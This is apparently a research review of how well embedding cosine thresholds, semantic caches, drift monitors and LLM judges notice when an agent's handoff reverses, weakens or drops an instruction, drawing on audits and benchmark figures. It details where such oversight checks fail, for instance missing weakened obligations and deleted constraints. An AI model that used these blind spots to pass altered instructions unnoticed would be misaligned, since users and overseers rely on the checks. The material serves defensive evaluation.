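These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. If the unchanged tokens match at a and the changed one at m, the average over n tokens is

a − (a − m)/n

The changed word lowers the score less in longer messages. With a = 0.98 and m = 0.60, the damaged message scores below the paraphrase only if it has four tokens or fewer.

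A missing "not" can also shift the vectors of neighbouring tokens, which the calculation leaves out. If ten neighbouring tokens dropped from 0.98 to 0.90, the damaged message would still score 0.956. For the message to score 0.90, the other 49 tokens would have to average about 0.906, so one missing word would have to affect nearly the whole message. Averaging alone does not produce this effect, but training can, as the encoders trained on entailment data show.

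In the SONAR example, the harmless insertion gave a cosine of 0.96 and the negation 0.98. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* also includes a larger test, in which a language model took two-sentence passages from US federal regulations and either reworded the second sentence slightly or made it contradict or distort the original. One detector compared each rewrite with the most similar passage in the regulations. It accepted the rewrite if the cosine was above 0.99, rejected it if the cosine was below 0.87, and left about half of all rewrites undecided. Of the 4,751 damaged passages it decided on, it accepted 1,185, or 25%. It rejected only 6 faithful rewrites, but the faithful rewrites changed just a few words. Freer paraphrases would have been much harder to accept at the same thresholds.

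In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) measured the effect of length by inserting either an article or the word "not" at random positions. They then compared the distribution of cosines for the two kinds of insertion, where an overlap of 0 means the distributions are fully separate and 1 means they are identical. For the multilingual encoder LaBSE, the overlap was 0.36 on short English sentences from the web and 0.56 on web sentences of all lengths. The exact values mean little, because random insertion often produces ungrammatical sentences and a misplaced "not" may not reverse anything. Their results for the encoder MPNet are also puzzling, since adding a single word often gave a cosine near −1. But the higher overlap when longer sentences were included agrees with the arithmetic, and a handoff is usually longer than the sentences in these tests.

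### Negation in medical and general-purpose embeddings

*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested several kinds of embedding model trained on 1.7 million medical articles. The best single model's scores correlated at 0.82 with experts' ratings of 100 sentence pairs. The team then negated some sentences or replaced words with antonyms, and compared the average cosines of the altered pairs with those of pairs experts had rated highly similar.

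| Model | Highly similar | Negated | Antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph Vector (the best single model) | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sent2vec | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| fastText skip-gram | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In all six models tested, contradictory sentences had higher average cosines than highly similar ones. This is weak evidence about current embeddings, because the groups contain only 11, 13 and 7 pairs and the models are much simpler than today's. The results are more informative about the benchmark. The Jaccard index, which only counts shared words, had a correlation of 0.75 with the experts' ratings, nearly as high as the best embedding model's. A good score on the benchmark is therefore little evidence that a model recognises contradictions.

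Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, ran a larger test on eight general-purpose embedding models. Cao used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A rule-based tool negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether each model placed the original sentence closer to its partner or to its negation.

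For pairs rated 0.8 or higher, which are close to full equivalence, the models ranked the partner above the negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, described on the rating scale as roughly equivalent but with some important information different or missing, they ranked the negation higher in 52%. A good brief could easily fall into this second group, since briefs often leave out whatever the next agent doesn't need. On these figures, a model would rank such a brief above a copy of the request with the opposite meaning only about half the time.

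The same paper reports a harder task, in which a model must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations and antonyms. The eight models averaged 59%, against 33% for guessing. Two older encoders, including MPNet, scored 31% and 35%. Greater size alone did not ensure a higher score. Of two embedding models built on 7-billion-parameter language models, one scored 82% and the other 59%, the same as the average of the much smaller models.

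### Results from 2026

*Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026) tests the text encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model from a current family, on 43 findings that can appear in CT reports. For a finding X, the phrases "X" and "no X" had a median cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for two different findings. Training the encoder further on sentences from the reports lowered these medians to 0.79 and 0.34. All the phrases moved apart, but the phrase closest to "no X" was still "X" for at least 42 of the 43 findings, so lower cosines after further training do not prove that a model has learned negation.

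A handoff can also attach the prohibition to the wrong thing, for example by turning "clean up staging, not production" into "clean up production, not staging". *The Sound of Absence* (2026) includes such swaps in a test of two models that match text descriptions to audio recordings. In the larger model, WAVE-7B, descriptions that differed only in which sound was negated had a similarity of 0.90, about the same as the 0.91 between a description and a plain mention of the same sounds. Changing whether a sound was present or absent moved the vector only 12% as far as replacing the sound with another. The similarities compare text with text, but the texts are search queries for audio, so the figures carry over to agent messages only by analogy.

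Not every current encoder fails, however: in the balanced audit by Frias, some do separate reversals from paraphrases.

### Training on negated sentences

Training data largely determines whether an encoder notices negation, so the obvious repair is to add negated sentences. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) collected about 17,000 sentences with a negated or contradictory counterpart. Most came from Wikipedia claims and their refutations. From these, the team kept only pairs with a Jaccard index of at least 0.55 and nearly equal length, so the two sentences differ in little besides the contradiction. A rule-based tool negated another 2,110 sentences from online reviews by adding or removing a negation at the verb. A language model then paraphrased each original, and the team added every pair in reverse order.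 The resulting dataset, CANNOT, has 68,780 pairs, half contradictory and half faithful.

The team used it, together with rated translations from WMT, to retrain two models. NegBLEURT starts from a very small version of BLEURT and learns to predict 0 for a negated pair and 1 for a paraphrase. NegMPNet starts from MPNet, a widely used sentence encoder, and learns by contrast. If s⁺ is the cosine between a sentence and its paraphrase, and each s⁻ the cosine with a sentence that should be far away, training minimises

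loss = −log( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻)) )

The loss falls when the paraphrase moves closer or the negated sentence moves away. The table shows how sensitive the scores were to planted translation errors. Larger numbers mean larger drops in score.

| Change | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
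| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Adjective or adverb removed | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Word misspelled | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Both retrained models react much more to negation, and the effect extends to antonyms, so they learned more than to look for the word "not". But neither became useful for numbers, and NegMPNet reacts less to a changed name than MPNet did. A handoff that named Priya instead of Dana would stand out even less than before. NegBLEURT reacts three times as strongly to a misspelled word as to a changed number, which would cause false alarms on messy but faithful text. (BLEURT-20 is a larger model than the one NegBLEURT started from, so those two columns are not a strict comparison of before and after.)

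The gain on negation depended mostly on the Wikipedia claims. When Anschütz and colleagues left them out, NegBLEURT's sensitivity to negation fell from 0.93 to 0.35 and its sensitivity to antonyms from 0.38 to 0.10. The claims make up most of the data, so the drop could reflect less data as well as less variety.

### Training on hedged sentences

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) aimed for more variety in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. They had GPT-3.5 negate each of 31,000 sentences in four ways. For a sentence about a plane flying in the clouds, the negations include a plane that is not flying, no plane flying, a "non-flying" plane, and a plane that is grounded. GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, with words such as "reportedly" or "it is not entirely clear". They then used contrastive learning to train MPNet, moving each sentence's embedding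 towards those of its hedged versions and away from those of its negated ones, and called the result HedgeMPNet.

| Test (higher is better) | MPNet | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR: searches that differ in a negation | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: searches with an exclusion, such as "apart from" | 69.3 | 46.8 | 73.1 |
| Ordinary sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
| Ordinary document search | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
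| Grouping texts by topic | 43.7 | 38.5 | 36.9 |
| Classifying texts | 65.1 | 70.8 | 69.7 |

In NevIR, each item has two queries and two documents, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing scores 25%. A model that ignores the negation ranks the documents the same way both times and gets no credit, which explains how MPNet could score 8%. HedgeMPNet scored 41%, a large improvement, but still failed on most items. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger language model that reads the query and both documents together, scored 74% without any special training.

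NegMPNet did worse than MPNet on exclusions and fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Its training data consists mainly of simple negations and contradictions, and this training apparently did not carry over to exclusions phrased with "apart from". A handoff can also state a restriction as an exclusion, as in "clean up everything except production", so a test that uses only "not" would overestimate such a model's accuracy.

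Both repairs lowered the average score on ordinary similarity tests by about three points and scores on document search by about seven. Some similarity tests showed larger losses. On the medical sentence pairs used by Blagec and colleagues, NegMPNet's score fell from 80 to 64. Adding hedged sentences to the training data reduced the loss on search only a little. On a smaller set of search tests, MPNet scored 48.5, a version trained on negation alone scored 30.9, and HedgeMPNet scored 34.6.

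Truong and colleagues' treatment of hedging is a disadvantage for handoffs. They assume that "I will probably go to school" is closer in meaning to "I will go to school" than the negated sentence is. This is reasonable for statements of fact, but in an instruction, changing "must not" to "should not" can turn a prohibition into advice. The hedging words that GPT-3.5 had to work into sentences include "should", "ought" and "might", so training on these sentences probably moves "you should not touch production" closer to "you must not touch production". One of the paper's tests, based on medical statements, gives hedged versions the highest target similarity. A higher score on that test could therefore mean that an encoder has become worse at detecting modal weakening.

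### Changing the weights instead of the model

Cao's repair, a small adapter, leaves the encoder as it is. It assumes that the vectors already contain information about negation, but that this information has too little influence on the cosine. The cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension of the vectors, so the method can measure what each dimension contributes. For a training example with an original sentence, a paraphrase and a negated version, it takes the term for dimension k in the cosine with the paraphrase and subtracts the corresponding term in the cosine with the negation. The average over all examples, v̄ₖ, is large if the dimension helps to tell the two apart. The weight of the dimension is then

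wₖ = e^(a × v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ e^(a × v̄ᵢ)

where a sets how strongly the weights favour the helpful dimensions. The adapter multiplies each dimension of both vectors by its weight before taking the cosine.

Giving some embedding dimensions more weight can correct the ranking of a paraphrase and a negation. In an invented example with three dimensions, for topic, wording and polarity, the request is (1, 0.5, 0.2), a paraphrase is (1, 0, 0.2) and the negated request is (1, 0.5, −0.2). The negation has a higher cosine similarity to the request (0.94) than the paraphrase does (0.90). Multiplying the polarity coordinate by three changes the cosines to 0.55 for the negation and 0.92 for the paraphrase, so the paraphrase correctly ranks higher.

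Real embeddings have no dimension reserved for polarity, so the gains are smaller. The eight models' average accuracy in choosing between a near-equivalent partner and a negated copy rose from 77% to 82%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 86.6 to 85.7. The same weights helped less on the harder task with three candidates, where accuracy rose from 59% to 61%. With weights learned from 200 examples of that task, accuracy rose to 74%, and more examples added little. The adapter also raised the average accuracy of the three embedding models based on large language models from 65% to 77%.

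This repair needs the fewest resources and doesn't affect other uses of the embeddings, because a developer can apply the weights only where negation matters. Cao tested it on negation and antonyms but not on numbers, names, omissions or weakened obligations. The step from 61% to 74% also suggests that the weights are specific to one form of negation, so a team would need examples of the reversals its own agents produce.

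Research on image search supports the idea that the information is present but has too little weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space. For a query such as "no umbrella", an image without an umbrella should score higher than one with an umbrella, but this happened in only about 11% of comparisons. Five variants that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle negation or sentence structure scored between 9% and 19%. When the team amplified the part of the query's vector that the object's name does not account for, the figure rose to about 66%. This failed for queries of the form "neither A nor B", because that part of the vector pointed the wrong way.

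A simpler change worked much better. Alshehri and colleagues had CLIP estimate the probability p that the object is in the image, and used 1 − p as the score for the negated query. With the same encoder, images without the object then scored higher in 89% of comparisons.

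## Similarity thresholds in agent software

Some agent software already uses a fixed cosine similarity threshold to keep, drop or reuse texts without human review. In August 2026, Frias audited one such deployed system and components from widely used packages. The audit used short software and clinical instructions, which resemble what agents pass on more closely than translations or encyclopedia sentences do.

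### Where the thresholds are

The audit covers four kinds of component. LlamaIndex and LangChain are toolkits for building applications on language models.

| Component | What it decides | Cosine threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in the deployed system | Does a rewritten instruction still mean the same? | 0.60 |
| Answer grader (LlamaIndex) | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 |
| Duplicate filter (LangChain) | Is this document redundant? | 0.95 |
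| Semantic cache | Can a stored answer serve a new question? | 0.80 |

The drift guard defines drift as 1 minus the cosine and raises an alarm when drift exceeds 0.4, meaning the cosine is below 0.60. Frias also searched public code for similar checks, opened 11 of the 36 candidates and found nine cosine thresholds, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. The cache in *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) has a default threshold of 0.90.

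How strict a threshold is depends on the embedding model. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), random pairs of queries had an average cosine similarity of about 0 with MiniLM and 0.69 to 0.76 with gte-base. A drift guard using gte-base with a threshold of 0.60 would accept the average pair of unrelated queries.

### Separating meaning from wording

For the request about Dana, the four variants that Frias gives each original text might look like this:

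| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Delete staging backups that are older than 30 days, but do not touch production without Dana's approval. | Remove any staging backup that is more than 30 days old; leave production alone unless Dana has signed off. |
| Opposite decision | Delete the staging backups older than 30 days, but do touch production without Dana's approval. | Clear out month-old copies on staging and go ahead with the live system too; nobody has to sign off. |

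The corpus covers two tasks, recognising whether two hypotheses are the same and whether a constraint survived a rewrite. It has ten originals for each task, which makes ten pairs per cell and 80 pairs in all.

People who write test cases without such a plan tend to fill only two of the cells: reversals worded much like the original and paraphrases worded very differently. A score that follows wording then ranks every reversal above every paraphrase. Frias simulated this by using only those two cells, with nine encoder configurations on both tasks. The AUROC was 0 in 13 of the 18 results and at most 0.04 in the rest. Among pairs with similar word overlap, the same configurations had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.815.

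The zeros therefore depend on the choice of examples as well as on the encoders. The other two kinds of example, near-copies that keep the meaning and free rewordings that reverse it, would probably have made the same encoders look almost perfect. The choice of examples also misled Frias, whose early headline finding was that reversals move an embedding less than paraphrases do. This was true in all 180 comparisons, but when word overlap was held equal, reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36.

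The unbalanced selection is still a fair model of the inputs to a deployed check if agents' errors are small edits and their faithful rewrites change the wording freely. But the handoff experiments found mostly omissions, so neither selection reproduces the mix in real handoffs.

### A guard that never raised an alarm

The deployed drift guard uses nomic-embed-text-v1.5, an open embedding model, and shortens its vectors to 256 numbers. Frias gave the guard 56 rewrites that damaged the meaning of an instruction and 15 that preserved it, and the guard accepted all 71. The damaged rewrites had cosine similarities of 0.832 to 0.9997 and the faithful ones 0.869 to 0.993, all far above the threshold of 0.60. One damaged rewrite, with a cosine similarity of 0.9608, changed an instruction to withhold the study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it.

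Catching 0 of 56 mainly reflects a threshold that no plausible rewrite would fall below, and a stricter one would have caught some of the damage. It is more revealing that no threshold worked well. Even when Frias chose the threshold with the answers known, the best balanced accuracy was 0.573 on the first set of rewrites and 0.550 on a second set, written separately. The guard's AUROC varied with the kind of damage:

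| Change | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation weakened ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every weakened instruction scored higher than every faithful rewrite. The figures for negations and deletions were near 0.5, so the score contained almost no information about them. The result for deletions matters most for handoffs. Each figure is based on a few damaged texts and five or ten faithful ones, so the exact values are uncertain. But in both sets, the figures for weakened obligations and changed quantities were well below those for negations and deletions.

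### Default thresholds and better encoders

On the balanced corpus, Frias tried five thresholds from real software: 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. With nine configurations and two tasks, this gave 90 results. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and the best was 0.700.

The packaged components did little better at their default settings. The answer grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, and it accepted correct answers 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In 20% to 90% of cases, the duplicate filter dropped a document that disagreed with the one it kept. If an agent retrieved one policy that requires Dana's approval and a nearly identical one that waives it, the filter could hide either from the agent. None of the four test suites that Frias examined contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite decisions, so the developers' own tests could not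 have revealed the problem.

Some encoders can distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase. When both shared about 72% of their words with the original, BGE reached an AUROC of 0.90 on hypotheses and 0.79 on constraints, and mxbai reached 0.895 and 0.82. On constraints, these encoders ranked a faithful text above a reversed one about four times in five. The guard's configuration was close to chance across the balanced corpus, at 0.535 and 0.44. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for BGE's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons at equal overlap were clearly better than chance.

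Even a good encoder needs a different threshold for near-copies than for free rewordings. The best thresholds for the two groups differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. If the best threshold were 0.95 for near-copies and 0.69 for rewordings, a guard set to 0.95 would reject many faithful rewordings, and one set to 0.69 would accept many single-word changes that reverse the meaning.

### Repairs that did not carry over to new text

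Frias tested three repairs on the two sets of rewrites from the drift guard test. In the table, 0.5 is chance in every row.

| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai and keep a single threshold | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Decide from cosine and word overlap together | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Replace the cosine with an entailment model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Switching to mxbai failed, even though it was one of the two best encoders when word overlap was equal. In the first set, the damaged rewrites shared more words with their originals (an average Jaccard index of about 0.65) than the faithful ones did (0.33), so wording again affected the similarity scores more than meaning did.

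The second repair takes this into account by fitting a logistic model to the cosine and the Jaccard index. Frias had predicted that it would work, and it did on the first set, where the faithful rewrites had Jaccard indices between 0.11 and 0.50 and high overlap was a useful warning sign. In the second set, their indices ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and high overlap was no longer useful as a warning. A team that had tested this repair only on its own examples would have deployed a check that performed barely better than chance on other people's examples.

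The entailment model's score fell the most, to 0.533. The second set has only ten faithful texts, so the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, and the model could be anywhere from useless to moderately helpful on such text. It judged whole texts, which is harder than judging one requirement at a time.

Another pipeline in the audit projected finished embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, and ranked texts by their distance there. For vectors of length 1, this cannot change the ranking. The ordinary distance between two such vectors is

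‖u − v‖ = √(2 × (1 − cos(u, v)))

and the hyperbolic distance always rises with it, so the most similar texts by cosine are also the closest after the projection.

The audit is small. Frias is a single author at a small company, and only one annotator labelled the texts. The balanced corpus has ten pairs per cell, all in one style of short command. A language model wrote the separate set in an isolated session, so that set isn't an independent person's work either. Only one deployed system went through the full test, so the result of 0 out of 56 doesn't show how drift guards perform in general.

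### False hits in semantic caches

Tests of semantic caches provide independent evidence on a much larger scale. These caches save money by reusing the stored answer to a similar earlier question. A false hit occurs when that answer doesn't fit the new question, such as when someone asks how to pause a subscription and gets instructions for cancelling it.

In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 search queries through a cache. The table gives shares of all requests.

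| Threshold | Chat: answered from cache | Chat: answered wrongly | Search: answered from cache | Search: answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

At a similarity threshold of 0.80, a common default, 40% of the cache's answers to search queries were wrong. At 0.99, errors were rare, but the cache answered only about a tenth of the queries.

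These error rates are overstated because the labels record whether two questions belong to the same class, not whether the stored answer is usable. Xin and Abouelseoud had an annotator check a sample without seeing the labels. They estimate that above a similarity of 0.97, 82% of the supposedly wrong chat answers and 88% of the supposedly wrong search answers were usable. Many of the questions differed only in word order or punctuation. Between 0.80 and 0.97, the annotator found only 12% of the supposedly wrong chat answers and 40% of the search answers usable. Correcting for both ranges gives error rates at the 0.80 threshold of very roughly 7% for chat and 22% for search. The samples are too small for more precise figures.

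Very similar questions from different users of a cache usually mean the same thing, because few users happen to ask the exact reverse of an earlier question. But an agent writes a handoff from the request, so the two will be similar whether or not the handoff preserves the request's intent. High cosine similarity is therefore weaker evidence of agreement in a handoff than in a cache.

Caches do badly on prompts that follow a template. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a test with synthetic prompts that had the same structure but different details, such as an item's name. Every hit by GPTCache, an open-source cache with a fixed threshold, was wrong. Templated handoffs that differ only in the date or approver could cause the same problem.

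The cache in PayPal's data analysis system uses cosine similarity to find candidate matches, then checks entities, intent, polarity and freshness separately. In *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that questions differing only in time period, polarity or intent have nearly identical embeddings. They report no false hits from the cache.

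Cache benchmarks do not show which encoders can detect a reversal. In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) tested nine embedding models on 74,265 sentence pairs and averaged the precision of cache hits over all hit rates from 0 to 100%. The model used in the audited drift guard scored 0.373 at its full vector length. A BGE model scored nearly the same, 0.372, although BGE did much better in Frias's audit.

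### Thresholds that learn

If one threshold doesn't suit all texts, a cache can adjust it. vCache, a more recent design, learns a separate rule for each stored question. It fits a curve to earlier cases in which that question was the closest match:

P(answer is correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (s − θ)))

Here s is the cosine, θ is the point at which half the answers are correct, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. The cache reuses an answer only if the estimated risk is low enough.

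Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, compared such designs on five streams of queries. They tested each stream with wrong answers limited to 0.5%, 1% and 2% of queries, for 15 tests in total. Fixed thresholds of 0.97 and 0.98 each exceeded the limit in six tests, and 0.99 exceeded it in five. A threshold calibrated on the first tenth of a stream produced wrong answers at 18 times the limit when later queries were of a different kind. vCache stayed within the limit in 14 tests, and the team's own method, which shares evidence between paraphrases, stayed within it in all 15.

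Both methods depend on feedback that a cache gets in normal operation. Each time it calls the language model, it can compare the new answer with the stored one. A handoff produces no second version for comparison, so a team would have to label handoffs itself.

This feedback also measures agreement with the model, not correctness. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of caches for agents, found that 62% to 92% of a vCache-style cache's hits were wrong when compared with the true answers, because the model that had supplied the stored answers was usually wrong. A check that compares each handoff with the previous one, instead of with the user's request, has a similar flaw, because once an agent has dropped the prohibition, every accurate copy of the damaged handoff passes.

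A second model that reads both texts together can also help, but it needs suitable training data. Xin and Abouelseoud used a small model to check cache hits with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.97. Without further training, the model increased the share of chat prompts answered from the cache by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points at the same error rate, but on search queries it did worse than a fixed threshold in five of six tests. After training on labelled pairs from the same source, it beat the fixed threshold in all 18 tests across three datasets.

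On messages sent to Comcast's Twitter support account after the training period, that training lowered the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.678. Only 1.0% of the candidate answers were reusable during the training period, compared with 5.2% later. As with the repairs that Frias tested, a method that worked on one set of texts did not always work on another.

### Drift over long runs

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, uses cosine similarity to monitor whether agents' behaviour changes over hundreds of interactions. The proposed Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, each between 0 and 1:

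ASI = 0.30 × consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries

Each of the four terms is an average of three measures. One of the consistency measures is the cosine between an agent's outputs for equivalent inputs at different times, and it makes up a tenth of the index. The monitor reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. If the index started at a typical value of 0.94, a fall in the cosine alone from 1 to 0 would lower it only to 0.84, and the monitor would not report drift.

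The index also compares each agent with its own first 20 interactions, not with what the user asked for, so an agent that ignored a constraint from the start and kept ignoring it would appear stable.

Rath's paper defines drift and lists things that developers could measure. All its results come from 847 simulated workflows, so they can't show how often deployed agents drift or how well cosine similarity detects drift. For example, the projected fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% depends on how Rath modelled the agents. Frias cites the paper as suggesting that embeddings are less sensitive than people to changes in meaning. But Rath mentions this only as a likely reason why the consistency measures fell by 45% while the boundary measures fell by 46%, and the study included no human ratings for comparison.

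## How reliably LLM judges notice a changed meaning

How far a developer can trust an LLM judge to compare a handoff with the request depends on how consistent and sensitive the judge is. A judge is consistent if its verdict stays the same when only the wording changes, and sensitive if its verdict changes when the meaning does. For the request about Dana, a judge should accept both the original wording and "leave production alone unless Dana has signed off", but reject "do touch production".

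Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define both properties as probabilities. If J(x) is the verdict on a text x, and T(x) is the same text after an edit, then

S = P(J(T(x)) = J(x)) for edits that keep the meaning

R = P(J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)) for edits that change the meaning

S measures consistency and R measures sensitivity, and neither limits the other. A judge that approves everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while a judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges average 0.5, so a combined score would not show which fault a judge has.

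Most research on judge reliability tests whether a judge's verdict stays the same when it should. Researchers swap the order of the answers, lengthen them or change their layout, and count how often the verdict changes. These tests are easy to run because any change is an error, so nobody has to know the right verdict. To test whether the verdict changes when it should, somebody must first establish that an edit changed the correct verdict. If a language model decides that, the test will miss any change in meaning that both this model and the judge overlook.

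High agreement with a public benchmark doesn't prove that a judge notices changed meaning either. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features such as length and punctuation, and the predictors picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs from four benchmarks. In one benchmark, always choosing the shorter answer would be right 59.7% of the time.

### Rubrics and references in 2024

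*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of both properties. GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to several hundred prompts and then damaged them in 22 ways, such as negating facts, changing numbers, removing essential facts or doing less than the prompt asked. People checked every damaged answer. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 516 had only harmless changes.

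The table shows how GPT-4-Turbo did as the judge. A miss means that the judge left the damaged answer's score unchanged, did not prefer the undamaged answer, or, in the last row, gave the damaged answer full marks.

| What the judge had to do | Factual errors missed | Instruction errors missed | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain and score one answer | 54% | 57% | 71% |
| The same, with a grading rubric | 73% | 80% | 96% |
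| Choose between two answers, with detailed rules | 42% | 61% | 72% |
| Score one answer against a correct reference | 11% | 49% | 63% |

Adding a rubric made the judge more consistent but less sensitive to changes in meaning. A developer who tested only harmless changes would have concluded that the rubric improved the judge.

Giving the judge a reference helped most, which is encouraging for handoffs because the user's request can always serve as one. Some of the gain came from greater strictness, since the judge also took marks off 37% of the harmless changes. But its average success rate across factual errors and harmless changes was still about 0.76, compared with 0.65 or less for the other rows. Llama-3-70B was too strict to be useful. With a reference, it gave full marks to only 1% of answers with factual errors, but also to only 13% of those with harmless changes.

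These judges are more than two years old, so the percentages are out of date. But the judges sometimes described the planted error in their explanation and left the score unchanged. This still matters for anyone building a check, because a program that reads only the score would miss the error.

### Small changes to a scientific claim

Chen and colleagues built their own test around whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some of their edits widen a claim, for example from "this basin" to "all basins". Others strengthen it by deleting a hedge or a condition, or by adding a word such as "substantially". Three people who did not know which sentence had been edited judged whether the claim had become too strong or too broad. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to change the meaning.

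The seven judges are all small or low-cost models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The team set a cut-off for each judge's grades so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits. On average, the judges then kept 94.5% of their verdicts after these edits but changed only 31.9% after edits that altered the meaning. Haiku was the most sensitive at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout the least at 9.3%.

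| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Broader quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to another domain | 44.5% |
| Condition deleted | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general rule | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% |
| Hedge deleted | 21.0% |
| Harmless: clauses reordered | 8.4% |
| Harmless: change of register | 5.3% |
| Harmless: change of format | 2.9% |

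All seven judges detected changes of strength less often than changes of scope, on average 26.2% of the time compared with 38.3%. When a condition was deleted, which is the edit most like dropping the age limit from the request about backups, the judges' verdicts stayed the same in about five in eight cases.

The figures apply only loosely to handoffs. All the edits make a claim stronger or broader, whereas an agent that turns "must not" into "try not to" makes an instruction weaker. The judges also graded claims, which is probably harder than saying whether two texts differ. Some judges used only a few points on the scale, so they could have detected a change without giving a different grade.

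Two kinds of supposedly harmless edit, both of which made the sentence longer, were dropped from the experiment because the annotators could not agree on them. The model that wrote the padding had used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. After a filter removed these phrases, one of the three annotators still thought that naming a thing more precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. Agents often add detail to a request when they pass it on, and people may also disagree about whether the more detailed version is faithful.

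### Reversed criteria

Another way to test sensitivity is to keep the text the same and reverse the criterion for judging it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with pass-or-fail criteria written by clinicians. They took 1,000 answers from Gemma and 1,000 from Llama, had Mistral-7B reverse one criterion for each answer, and checked the results by hand. The verdict flipped, as it should have, for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

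The judge in both cases was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024; Gemma and Llama only wrote the answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger or newer judges.

The percentages also overstate how often even this judge went wrong. In 82% of the Gemma cases and 65% of the Llama cases, it failed the answer on both the original criterion and the reversed one. That is sometimes correct. For example, if "recommends a blood test" becomes "advises against a blood test", an answer that never mentions blood tests fails both.

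A second experiment by the same team avoids this problem. For each pair, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it, and Qwen judged each answer separately. Both verdicts were right in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both were wrong in 17.8%. In the rest, Qwen gave the two answers the same verdict. These counts imply that Qwen accepted 59% of the satisfying answers and rejected 60% of the violating ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge this weak could not protect the production system in the request about Dana.

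### Violations planted in agent transcripts

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for testing judges. The team used it to test four larger judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick), using ten source texts from each of two safety benchmarks. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected label.

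| What changed | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning reversed | 50% | 63% |
| Text paraphrased | 58% | 72% |
| Layout changed (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% |
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 83% | 68% |

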